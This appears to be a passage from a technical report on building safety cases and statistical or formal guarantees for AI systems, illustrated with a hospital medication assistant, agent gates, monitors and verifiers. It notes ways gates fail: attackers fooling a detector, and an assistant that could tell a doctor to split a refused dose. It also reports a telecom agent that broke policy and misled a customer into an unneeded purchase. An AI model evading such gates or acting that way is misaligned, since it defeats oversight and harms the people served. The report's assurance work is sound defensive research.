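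1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

The product method assumes that the doubts are independent and gives

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The sum-of-doubts bound holds even if the components aren't independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. The probability that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of their separate failure probabilities, however the failures are related.

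They assigned illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three claims with evidence, and further values to the side-claims. The sum-of-doubts method gave an overall confidence of zero, and the product method gave about 20%. They then calculated that reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components under either method. With the sum of doubts, the components share a total doubt of 5%, so each may have at most 0.05/7, or 0.71%. The product method requires the seventh root of 0.95, which is 0.9927.

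The ward's case has nine components, four in each branch and one side-claim for the split between orders and replies. Each would need about 99.4% confidence, before the hospital adds the claim about staff catching false replies. A perfect proof of one component would barely lower the confidence needed in the others. If one of Barrett and colleagues' seven components were certain, the other six would still need 99.2% each. The hospital would gain more confidence in its case by checking the weights and the rules than by replacing a good solver with a flawless one.

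The numbers for the individual components are hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters would prove justified. For example, the panel gave 67% to the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The estimates were fairly repeatable, with standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs. On a selection of forecasting questions, the panel was also better calibrated than predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. But neither result shows that the estimates for the safety case were right, since nobody knows the correct values.

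In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view. Both formulas also penalise thoroughness, because each added claim that carries any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute values and recommend using them mainly to compare arguments or find the weakest parts.

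### Would a second argument help?

Barrett and colleagues suggest that using several different arguments for the same claim might lower the confidence required in each component, but they don't calculate by how much. Suppose the hospital has two arguments, each sufficient by itself, with independent doubts. The claim loses its support only if both fail, so for 95% confidence overall, each argument can have a √0.05, or 22.4%, chance of failing. Splitting that among seven components allows 3.2% doubt in each, so the required confidence per component falls from 99.3% to 96.8%. With three independent arguments, it would be 94.7%.

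The ward's two branches don't help in this way because they support different claims, and the main claim needs both. A second argument for the claim about orders could be that a pharmacist recalculates every dose. But if the pharmacist and the gate take the patient's weight from the same record, the two arguments can fail together. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, both checks will let an overdose through.

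Suppose the shared doubt about the record is 3% and the other doubts are independent. Two arguments together can still reach 95% confidence, but the other six components in each now need 97.6%. If the shared doubt is above 5%, no number of arguments based on that record can reach 95%. Weighing the patient again would then help more than adding another calculation.

### Proposals for AI systems

Safety cases for AI also have to deal with questions that the ward's tree leaves out. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose an overall argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity. An integrated one brings the social, ethical and technical reasoning together so that reviewers can trace it, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice.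 For the ward, a balanced case would need a separate claim about dialysis patients, because the 95% average doesn't protect them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies types of claim, argument and evidence, and combines them in reusable templates. Under this classification, the ward's certificates would count as evidence from formal methods and its calibration results as empirical evidence. The paper also offers four patterns for recurring problems with AI: developers discover some capabilities only after training, testers may have no reliable answers to compare the system's outputs with, models keep changing, and a decision may depend on a risk threshold. It applies the approach to a government system that evaluates tenders.

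When there are no reliable answers, Lee and colleagues' pattern compares the AI system with whatever it would replace, to support the claim that the AI system adds no risk. They point out that often nobody has formally certified the existing system. A hospital could show that its assistant makes no more errors than junior doctors do, but it would still have to argue that the doctors' error rate is acceptable and that the assistant's errors are as easy to catch.

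Templates may save work and help writers notice missing claims. But Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because the arguments need to fit a particular system and its context. A hospital that copied the ward's table without checking that all its own orders pass a gate could have a complete diagram that relies on a false side-claim.

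### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that research has shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists critics who also complain of too little guidance on building good arguments and a dependence on the culture of regulation.

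The bias gets worse when organisations treat a safety case only as a required document. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), these organisations tend to write it after the system is finished, when it can no longer influence the design. Engineers call such safety cases "shelf-ware".

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a serious concern but reject the premise that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues give a similar reply to Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They say that in established practice, working on a safety case means collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made at every stage,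 not just because they pass their final tests.

These replies describe good practice, but they don't show that a company with a launch date will follow it. The Nimrod's safety case shows that organisations can fail to do so even when lives depend on it. Barrett and colleagues take a more practical approach, accepting that the writers will be biased and recommending that other people be given the task of finding flaws, as a court sets a prosecutor against a defence lawyer. People inside the organisation challenge the case first, then outsiders do. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

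Such reviews take a lot of work. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. To test whether language models could help, they had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old models, review four existing cases. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of three prompt styles and four review criteria, which made 960 reviews.

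The four models gave similar average ratings but disagreed about individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was below zero in nine of the 12 combinations of prompt and criterion, and its highest value was 0.15. One person rated the usefulness of the reviews, so those ratings are less certain than the measure of agreement.

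The models found some real gaps. In a safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both flagged that the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" had no supporting evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrongly flagged a claim about underinfusion as lacking evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label, G3. In a case for a self-driving system, DeepSeek-R1 identified that two claims, one about design and one about operation, relied on the same test logs, and that the logs might not cover both.

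All four models sometimes invented details or overlooked claims that the writers had marked as unfinished. They also raised false alarms about supporting documents that Yu and colleagues hadn't been able to give them. Newer models would probably do better, but without the supporting documents, any reviewer, human or AI, can check only the written reasoning. On the ward, that reviewer might ask whether every order passes the gate, but would need the pharmacy's records to find the 12 orders that didn't.

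## Joining logical checks to statistical bounds

The ward's safety case used the verifier for orders and the conformal filter for replies, but a verifier and a statistical method can also support the same claim. The statistical method can estimate facts that the verifier needs but nobody knows for certain, such as where a person will be in two seconds. The verifier can also help the statistical method by scoring answers so they can be ranked, labeling the calibration set, or filtering what the method releases.

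### Proving that a robot keeps its distance

Suppose a robot carrying medicines along the ward's corridor must stay at least 0.5 m from a walking nurse for the next three seconds. A formal method could check a planned route against this rule if it had the nurse's future positions, but it has only a neural network's predictions of them.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that replace each unknown position with a region. The calibration set consists of recorded walks, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Conformal prediction uses these scores to draw a circle around each new prediction. Suppose the circles for the three seconds have radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, and the nurse stays inside all of them with probability at least 95%. When she does, her distance from the robot at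 each second is at least the predicted distance minus that second's radius.

| Time | Radius | Predicted distance, first plan | Smallest distance, first plan | Predicted distance, slower plan | Smallest distance, slower plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 0.7 m |
| 3 s | 0.6 m | 1.3 m | 0.7 m | 1.2 m | 0.6 m |

The first plan fails the check at two seconds because 0.4 m is below the limit, but the slower plan passes. Whenever the nurse is inside all three circles, geometry guarantees that a robot following the slower plan obeys the rule. She is inside all three with probability at least 95%, so the robot obeys the rule with at least that probability. The logical step does not lower this bound, however complicated the rule is. Lindemann and colleagues write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation with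 operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The notation could also express "if the nurse enters the lift, wait outside until she leaves".

A failed check doesn't prove that a plan is dangerous. Under the first plan, the nurse would come too close only if she were near the edge of her circle on the robot's side.

The 95% guarantee has to hold for all the circles together. If each circle had its own 95% guarantee, the chance that at least one of the three failed could be as high as 15%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted failure rate by the number of time steps. With 20 steps and a permitted failure rate of 5%, each circle may fail only 0.25% of the time. By the rank rule, that requires at least 399 recorded walks instead of 19. The circles also become larger than necessary, because a prediction that is wrong at one moment is usually wrong at the next, and the division doesn't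 account for this overlap.

A better method gives each recorded walk a single score. It divides the error at each step by a typical large error for that step, taken from separate walks, and keeps the largest ratio. If the typical large errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, a walk with errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 m has ratios of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so its score is 0.75. One threshold on these scores covers every step at once. Without the division, the large errors at the last step would determine the threshold and make the early circles too big.

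Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians, with 596 calibration walks and 20 steps over 2.5 seconds. The target was 95% coverage. Dividing the failure rate gave 99.4%, so the regions were larger than necessary, while the single score gave 94.6% with smaller regions.

The robot can also replan at every step using new predictions. The guarantee then depends only on the circles for one step ahead, which are smaller and are calibrated together over the whole trip. But the theorem assumes that a safe plan exists at every step. If the nurse turns suddenly in a narrow corridor, there may be no safe plan, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. The basic version also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how people move, but a nurse who steps aside for it may walk differently from the people in the calibration set.

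The same regions can be used to warn of trouble while a system is running. In a simulated F-16 flight, the rule required an altitude of at least 100 feet throughout five seconds, and a speed of at most 650 feet per second whenever the aircraft was below 300 feet. Slightly more than halfway through, a program predicted the rest of the flight and calculated a lower bound on its safety margin, which is how far the flight would stay from breaking the rule. Lindemann and colleagues tried two ways of calculating this bound, again with a 95% target. Calibrating the error in the predicted margin directly gave a tight bound, which held in 93.4% of tests. Drawing regions around all the future states and taking the worst case gave a looser bound, which held far more often than required. The looser bound also shows which part of the rule is at risk, so a pilot could tell a speed problem from an altitude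 problem.

### Uncertain facts in a gate

A gate on an AI agent has a similar problem when its rule depends on something no program can establish for certain. For example, a hospital might forbid its agent to send sensitive files outside the hospital, but have only a classifier's estimate of how likely a file is to be sensitive. The obvious solution is to treat a file as sensitive if the estimate is at or above a cut-off, such as 50%.

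*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how cut-offs lose information. In one example, an agent tries to pass on text based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% probability of containing confidential information and the other 25%. Both fall below the cut-off, so the gate allows the action, yet the probability that at least one message contains confidential information could be as high as 70%.

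Their method carries the probabilities through the rules, which they write in Datalog, a language of if-then statements. In a longer example, an agent removes private details from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 90% and file B with probability 20%, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The rules say that the redacted file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, and that the merged file is sensitive if either the redacted file or file B is.

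Nobody has shown that the three facts are independent. If they were, the redacted file would be sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the merged file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. Without independence, the risk for the merged file could be anywhere between 20% and 30%. In 100 runs, all 10 redaction failures might happen when A is sensitive, and B might be sensitive in 20 different runs, so the merged file would be sensitive in 30. If all 10 failures happened in the 20 runs where B is sensitive, the merged file would be sensitive in only those 20. A gate that blocks at 30% should block this action, because the risk could be that high.

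The error from assuming independence can be much larger. If the redaction tool has a 10% failure rate because it doesn't recognise a certain kind of name, running it twice leaves the rate at 10%, since it misses those names both times. Assuming independence would give a rate of 1%.

To find the worst case exactly, a program lists every combination of true and false facts, then finds the probabilities for these combinations that make a leak most likely while still matching the known figures. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, but its size doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Because the approximation drops some constraints, its answer can be above the true maximum but never below it. The gate may therefore block some actions whose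 worst-case risk is within the limit, but it never allows one whose worst-case risk is over the limit, provided the input probabilities are right.

Those inputs need their own evidence. An engineer can run a redaction tool on labelled documents, for example, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate. Four failures in 100 documents give a bound of 8.9% at 95% confidence.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 command-line tasks from the InterCode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. The figures below are for InterCode, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. Security is the share of over-limit actions that a gate blocked, and utility is the share of blocked actions that were over the limit.

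| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast worst-case bound | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100%, 100%, 100% | 97.9%, 97.9%, 97.1% |
| Sampling that assumes independence | 60.0%, 70.2%, 63.6% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| A cut-off for each fact | 71.6%, 70.2%, 93.9% | 98.6%, 100%, 96.9% |

The new method took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with one second for Praline. On ATBench it took 0.3 seconds and Praline took seven, but the new method was slower than Praline on a third benchmark, which had more complicated dependencies.

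These results don't show how many leaks the gate would prevent. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random and counted an action as "over the limit" if the exact worst-case calculation put it there, so the 100% security follows from the mathematics. The utility figures are more informative because they show that the fast bound stays close enough to the exact one to cause almost no extra blocking, though the researchers could check this only on tasks small enough for the exact calculation.

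Assuming independence can also make a gate too strict. In another test, Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together. Overlapping risks add up to less than independent ones, so this time sampling overestimated the danger. At the 20% limit, only 60.6% of sampling's blocks were justified, compared with 98.2% for the new method, which could account for the overlap.

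Without such information, the worst case becomes useless on long tasks. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the chances were independent. A gate would then have to stop every such export or ask a person to approve it. Engineers must also write a rule for what each tool does to sensitive data, which is hard when an agent writes its own scripts.

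The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail, which is a strong assumption for a security gate. Someone can make the detector fail every time by writing a patient's name in a form it misses.

### A verifier that ranks answers

The verifier can also provide inputs to the statistical method. The least risky input is the score, because a bad score doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

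*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a verifier in this way. The verifier is a neural network that rates answers, but the method, Conditional Factuality Control, also accepts a program that checks a formal rule. A language model produces several candidate answers, and the verifier scores each one, with lower scores for better answers. For each calibration question, the method records the lowest score among the correct candidates. It uses these scores to set a threshold for new questions and keeps every candidate at or below it. The method guarantees that at least one kept candidate is correct with the chosen probability.

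The threshold varies with the question's difficulty, which the method estimates from features such as the candidates' average score. It fits the threshold with the same kind of quantile regression that Cherian, Gibbs and Candès used to filter claims. In a simulation with a 90% target, a single threshold reached 90% overall but only 57.4% in the worst of ten difficulty groups. The variable threshold raised the worst group to 88.7% and kept slightly fewer candidates, 15.5 instead of 16.7 out of 50.

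The gains on real questions were smaller. On school mathematics problems with a 95% coverage target, coverage in the worst of five groups rose from 79.9% to 88.5%, and the average number of answers kept fell from 4.7 to 2.4. But keeping only the top-ranked answer to each problem gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group, so the method added two points on the hardest questions while keeping more than twice as many answers.

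On trivia questions with an 80% coverage target, the method reached only 76.2%. The version that Ye and colleagues tested drops any candidate the model produced after the best-rated one, and the theorem doesn't account for that step. A version that keeps the full list and adds a safety margin reached 80.1%. Its coverage in the worse of two groups was 76.3%, compared with 65.1% for a single threshold.

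A formal verifier that only accepts or rejects gives crude scores. All accepted candidates tie, as do all rejected ones, so the only useful choices are to keep the accepted candidates or to keep everything. Suppose the target is 90%, but the verifier rejects every correct candidate for one question in five. Keeping only the accepted candidates would miss the target, so the method has to keep everything. Combining the verdict with a second score, such as how often the model repeats an answer, would give the method more options, though no score helps if all the candidates are wrong.

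A hospital may prefer a bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studied how well a small set of labels can support such a bound. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires at least 22 accepted calibration answers, even if none is wrong, when the threshold is fixed in advance. The minimum rises to 51 when the procedure chooses among 20 thresholds. Balaji had between 67 and 158 calibration problems for each of seven small language models. With a target of three-quarters of the model's base risk, the standard procedure issued a certificate at most 10% of the time for 15 of 21 combinations of model and score.

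A certificate can be less reliable when the procedure rarely issues one, because calibration sets that produce no certificate count as successes toward the confidence level. If a procedure may err with probability δ and issues a certificate with probability *p*, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/*p*, or 100% when *p* is no larger than δ. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Its overall failure rate was still about 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. Most of the wrong certificates missed their target by little, typically 4% to 12% of its value. Even so, a hospital that receives such a certificate should ask how often the procedure issues one.

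### A verifier that filters answers

A verifier can also act as a hard filter, so that the assistant releases only outputs the verifier accepts. If the filter is already in place when the hospital collects its calibration set, it is part of the system, and the guarantee covers the filtered output.

If the hospital adds the filter after calibration, the effect depends on what is guaranteed. A guarantee that every kept claim is true still holds, because deleting more claims can't add a false one. But if the filter wrongly removes the correct dose for 5% of questions, a 90% guarantee that at least one candidate is correct can fall to 85%. The error rate among released answers can rise or fall, depending on the verifier's mistakes.

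Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong. The verifier accepts 16 of the wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 20%, and rejects 10 of the 920 right ones, a false-reject rate of about 1.1%. It has then accepted 926 answers, of which 16 are wrong, or 1.7%. In general, with base error *e*, false-accept rate *f* and false-reject rate *r*, the error among accepted answers is

*ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)).

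The next table applies the same verifier to assistants of different quality.

| Wrong among all answers | Rejected by the verifier | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 24% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 16.8% |

The false-accept rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the answers that users receive. False rejects also matter because they remove right answers from the accepted pool. In the AWS test, Automated Reasoning checks accepted only 1.8% of the wrong answers, but they accepted so few valid ones that 5.6% of the accepted answers were wrong.

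The calculation assumes one attempt per question. Many systems generate several answers and release the one the verifier scores highest, which favours wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Balaji tested this by picking the highest-scoring of 32 attempts. In three of the four cases where the procedure still issued certificates, the error among accepted answers was 12% to 52% above the target. A hospital that selects answers this way should calibrate on the selected answers.

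### A verifier that labels the calibration set

Letting the verifier decide which calibration answers are correct saves a pharmacist the time of labelling them. It is also the verifier's riskiest role, because the guarantee then applies to its verdicts rather than to whether the answers are correct.

Experiments with random labelling mistakes make the risk look small. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels in their calibration set of image descriptions, the share of descriptions that their method withheld entirely rose from 25% to 77%, while the true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026), which has language models judge which of two responses is better, found the same pattern. With 20% of labels flipped, its method withheld nearly every judgement in many settings.

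Random label flips don't break the guarantee because most claims are true. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, flipping 10% of the labels marks 95 true claims as false and only 5 false claims as true. The method then counts 140 errors instead of 50 and becomes stricter.

A verifier's mistakes are usually systematic. If a translation error drops the words "twice a day", the verifier will label every overdose of that kind as correct. Calibration then undercounts errors, which makes the threshold too lenient.

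Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the two failure rates. If the real one is *e*, the verifier will measure

*r* + (1 − *f* − *r*)*e*.

The middle column of the table above follows from this formula. At a real failure rate of 1%, the measured rate is 1.9%, because most of the verifier's rejections are mistakes. At a real rate of 8%, the measured rate is 7.4%, so the claim "measured failures are below 7.5%" would be true even though the real rate is higher. With the same real rate, the measured rate would be only 5% if the verifier accepted half of the wrong answers. More verdicts make the estimate of the measured rate more precise but don't bring it closer to the real rate. After a hard filter, the measured rate among the 926 released answers is zero, although 16 of them are wrong.

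A small human-labeled sample can correct this. Suppose pharmacists check 500 randomly chosen answers and find 40 wrong. The verifier accepted 8 of those 40 and rejected 5 of the 460 correct answers, which gives the same error rates as before. The hospital wants to show that the real failure rate is below α = 10%, with at most a 5% chance of certifying an assistant that fails more often. It also has the verifier's verdicts on 10,000 other answers.

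The formula converts the 10% limit into a measured rate of α′ = 8.98%. Feng and colleagues then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in all three estimates:

1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/10,000 + α²*f*(1 − *f*)/40 + (1 − α)²*r*(1 − *r*)/460 ).

The margin is 1.35 percentage points, so the hospital can certify the assistant if the verifier rejects fewer than 7.6% of the 10,000 answers. The assistant passes at a rejection rate of 7.4%. The 500 human labels alone would not have been enough, because certification would then have required that at most 38 of the labelled answers be wrong.

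The margin relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate when counts are small. If the verifier had caught all 40 wrong answers, the formula would use a detection rate of exactly 100% and include no uncertainty about that rate.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that takes the verifier's failure rate on the large sample and adds the average difference between human and verifier labels on the small one, without estimating the two error rates separately. Here that is 7.4% plus 0.6 percentage points, or 8%. Feng and colleagues found that versions of this method were better at certifying good models than their own method was. They still prefer to estimate the error rates separately because the rates show what is wrong with a verifier and help in choosing a better one.

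Human labels can also show which individual verdicts to distrust. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses one set of labels to turn the opinions of several language-model judges into a probability that an answer is correct. It then applies conformal prediction with a separate set of labels to mark each answer "correct", "incorrect" or both. A hospital could send the undecided answers, those marked as both, to a pharmacist.

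In the certification example, even an unlimited number of further verdicts from the verifier would raise the permitted rejection rate only from 7.6% to 7.7%, because most of the uncertainty is in how often the verifier misses a wrong answer, which was measured on just 40 wrong answers.

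## Adding up evidence of different strengths

The ward's evidence includes a certified failure rate for the assistant's answers, a gate that never passes an order above the recorded limit, and perhaps a set of practice cases in which testers counted broken rules. The chief pharmacist has to decide what conclusions about the whole system this evidence supports. Simple arithmetic is enough to combine risk bounds with exact results, but not to add in test counts.

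### The union-bound rule

Suppose each request from a doctor produces one reply and one drafted order. At most 5% of replies contain a false claim. The software mistranslates at most 1% of drafts when it passes them to the gate, for example sending 280 mg a day when the draft says "280 mg twice a day". Both figures are risk bounds with δ = 2.5%. In 1,000 requests, the hospital can expect at most 50 replies with a false claim and at most 10 translation errors, so at most 60 requests with either fault. The number is lower if some requests have both faults, because the sum counts them twice.

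The same reasoning works for any two events A and B:

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B).

Mathematicians call this inequality the union bound, and the hospital needs it twice. For the faults, it gives 5% + 1% = 6%. For the samples, it gives the chance that at least one of the two was misleading, which is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. In general, *m* risk bounds on the same system limit the total failure rate to

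ε₁ + … + εₘ, with confidence at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δₘ).

The exact gate adds nothing to either sum.

| Evidence | ε | δ | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few replies contain a false claim | 5% | 2.5% | New questions resemble the labelled ones, and the labels are right |
| Few drafts reach the gate mistranslated | 1% | 2.5% | The checked drafts were a random sample, and the checkers were right |
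| The gate passes no order above the limit | 0 | 0 | Every order goes through the gate, and the rules and the patient's record are right |
| All three together | 6% | 5% | All of the above |

The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 6% of requests have any of these faults, if all the assumptions hold.

The rule doesn't require the faults to be independent. If they were, the total failure rate would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%, only slightly below the hospital's summed bound of 6%. With many components, the bound can be far above the true rate. If twenty components each fail on 1% of requests, the summed bound is 20%, but the true rate is 1% if they all fail on the same requests.

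The bounds must also cover the same cases. If only 200 of 1,000 questions lead to an order, all 50 false replies might be among those 200. A quarter of the orders would then come with a false reply, so the hospital couldn't claim 6% for orders.

The 1% for translation is the most optimistic number in the example. To support it at δ = 2.5%, the hospital would have to check 368 translations and find no errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal language for planning problems. A dose order is much simpler than a planning problem, but if two-thirds of translations were wrong, the sum would be too high to be useful.

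### Doubt about the assumptions

Neither the failure rate ε nor the sampling error δ covers the possibility that an assumption is false. The hospital can make δ as small as it likes by labelling more answers, but the guarantee still may not hold if next winter's questions differ from last summer's.

If an assumption fails, the failure rate could be anything. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated classifiers on one set of network traffic and ran them on another. In all 12 tests, every prediction set missed the correct label, and almost all the sets were empty, although the classifiers' top choice was still right in up to 78% of cases.

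Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that some assumption in the table is false. Adding this doubt to the procedure's 5% error rate, as in the arithmetic for safety arguments, leaves at least 85% confidence in the 6% claim. That figure is rough because it combines a long-run error rate with one person's judgement.

An audit can sometimes replace an assumption with a measured rate. If it shows that at most one recorded weight in 1,000 is badly wrong, the hospital adds 0.1% to ε and the audit's own δ to the sum of the δs.

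### Restating a marginal guarantee

The 5% for replies must be a risk bound, not a marginal conformal guarantee, which has no δ because it averages over possible calibration sets. Li proves that adding marginal guarantees limits the average failure rate over all the systems those calibration sets could have produced, but not the failure rate of the system in use.

With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the usual rule sets the threshold at the 951st smallest score. The chance that this hospital's failure rate is above 5% is then about 48%. If the hospital used that 5% in the sum without adjustment, its confidence in the 6% total would be about 50%, not 95%.

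The hospital can restate the guarantee with δ = 2.5% in two ways. It can keep the threshold and claim a failure rate of at most 6.4%, which raises the total to 7.4%. Or it can keep the 5% limit and move the threshold to the 964th smallest score, which means deleting more text. The 6.4% and the 964th score both come from the Beta distribution of coverage.

For this restatement, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. The hospital must also fix the target before it sees any results. If it sets the target from the observed number of errors, Dietrich and colleagues' correction divides δ by the number of calibration cases plus one. A simpler option is to fix the threshold, label a fresh sample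 and calculate a bound from the errors in that sample.

### Overlapping failures and interactions

When the hospital can check for all the faults on the same requests, it can count the requests with any fault and bound that rate directly. Suppose it names seven rules in advance and 114 independent test runs break none of them. At 95% confidence, the rate of runs that break at least one rule is then at most 2.6%. Bounding each rule separately and adding the seven bounds would give about 30%, because each bound gets only a seventh of the permitted δ and is therefore looser.

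Li compared the two approaches on a pair of classifiers that detect a network attack and then identify its type. The direct bound was 13.7% lower than the sum when there were enough test cases, but higher when there were too few. The sum is still necessary when nobody can observe all the stages together, for example because they come from different suppliers.

For two stages, subtracting the overlap from the sum gives the exact answer. With three or more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a total that is too low. Suppose three checks all fail on the same 5 cases out of 100. Their failures add up to 15, and each of the three pairs overlaps in 5 cases, so subtracting all three overlaps gives zero, although the true number is 5. Li proves that a valid bound can subtract only the overlaps that link the stages without forming a loop. For three stages that means two overlaps,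 which here gives 15 − 10 = 5.

A sum also covers only the listed faults. Suppose the day shift and the night shift each order 200 mg for the same patient. Each order passes a 300 mg limit, but together they exceed it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for monitoring AI risk, adds a term to the sum for such interactions. According to the paper, developers of complex systems may have to estimate this term instead of assuming it is small.

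### An assurance ledger

Test counts and partial checks don't fit into the sum at all. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives each piece of evidence a type and allows only certain combinations. Applied to the ward, the types would work like this:

| Type of claim | Example | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | No order above the recorded limit passes the gate | Adds zero, if the assumptions hold |
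| Test-suite result | None of 200 practice orders broke the rule | Gives no rate for real use without an argument that the practice orders represent it |
| Upper risk bound | At most 5% of replies contain a false claim | Adds its ε and δ |
| Lower risk bound | At least one reply in a million is harmful | Can't serve as an upper bound |
| Descriptive | An alarm catches 70% of failures | Adds nothing |

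The assurance ledger is a list of obligations, each with the standard its evidence has to meet. An obligation is established if the evidence meets that standard for the right system. It is addressed but not established if some available method could check it, but the evidence is missing, insufficient or contrary. It is unaddressed if no available method can produce the required kind of evidence.

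Huang proves that a checker can always give the correct verdict only if the information it reads determines the answer. For example, suppose two patients both have a recorded weight of 60 kg, but one actually weighs 45 kg. A gate that reads only the record must treat them alike, so it can't be right about both patients' true limits.

Evidence also applies only to the system that produced it. Huang defines a system by its model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, so adding a gate creates a new system. If the hospital measured its 5% before installing the gate, it can't combine that figure with the gate's zero unless it argues that the replies haven't changed. They might have changed, because an assistant whose order is refused could tell the doctor to split the dose.

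### What 456 telecom runs established

Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs from τ²-bench, four for each of 114 tasks in which an AI agent handles customers' phone problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the agent and GPT-4.1 played the customer, both models from 2025. Huang took 20 rules from the company's policy and its troubleshooting guide, and people checked them.

Huang then added four methods one at a time. The benchmark's outcome check tests whether the agent reached the required result. A rule checker checks the whole log for broken rules. A third program tests whether the information the agent had supported certain actions, and a monitor predicts failure from the early steps of a run. These are simple versions of published methods, so the counts illustrate how the ledger works but don't measure the methods' accuracy. The counts also exclude a formatting rule that the agent broke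 in 452 runs.

| Method added | Runs it flagged | Total flagged so far | Runs only it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Check on supporting information | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Early-warning monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

In one run, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, which the policy forbids. The outcome check counted the run as a success because it required only that the agent hand the customer over to a person, but the rule checker flagged the violation. In another run, the agent told a customer twice that she had plenty of data left, and then sold her a $2 top-up. The sale broke no rules, but it would have been justified only if she had run out of data. The check on supporting information flagged it.

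No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but each method checks only for its own kind of failure, so this isn't evidence that the agent behaved correctly in them.

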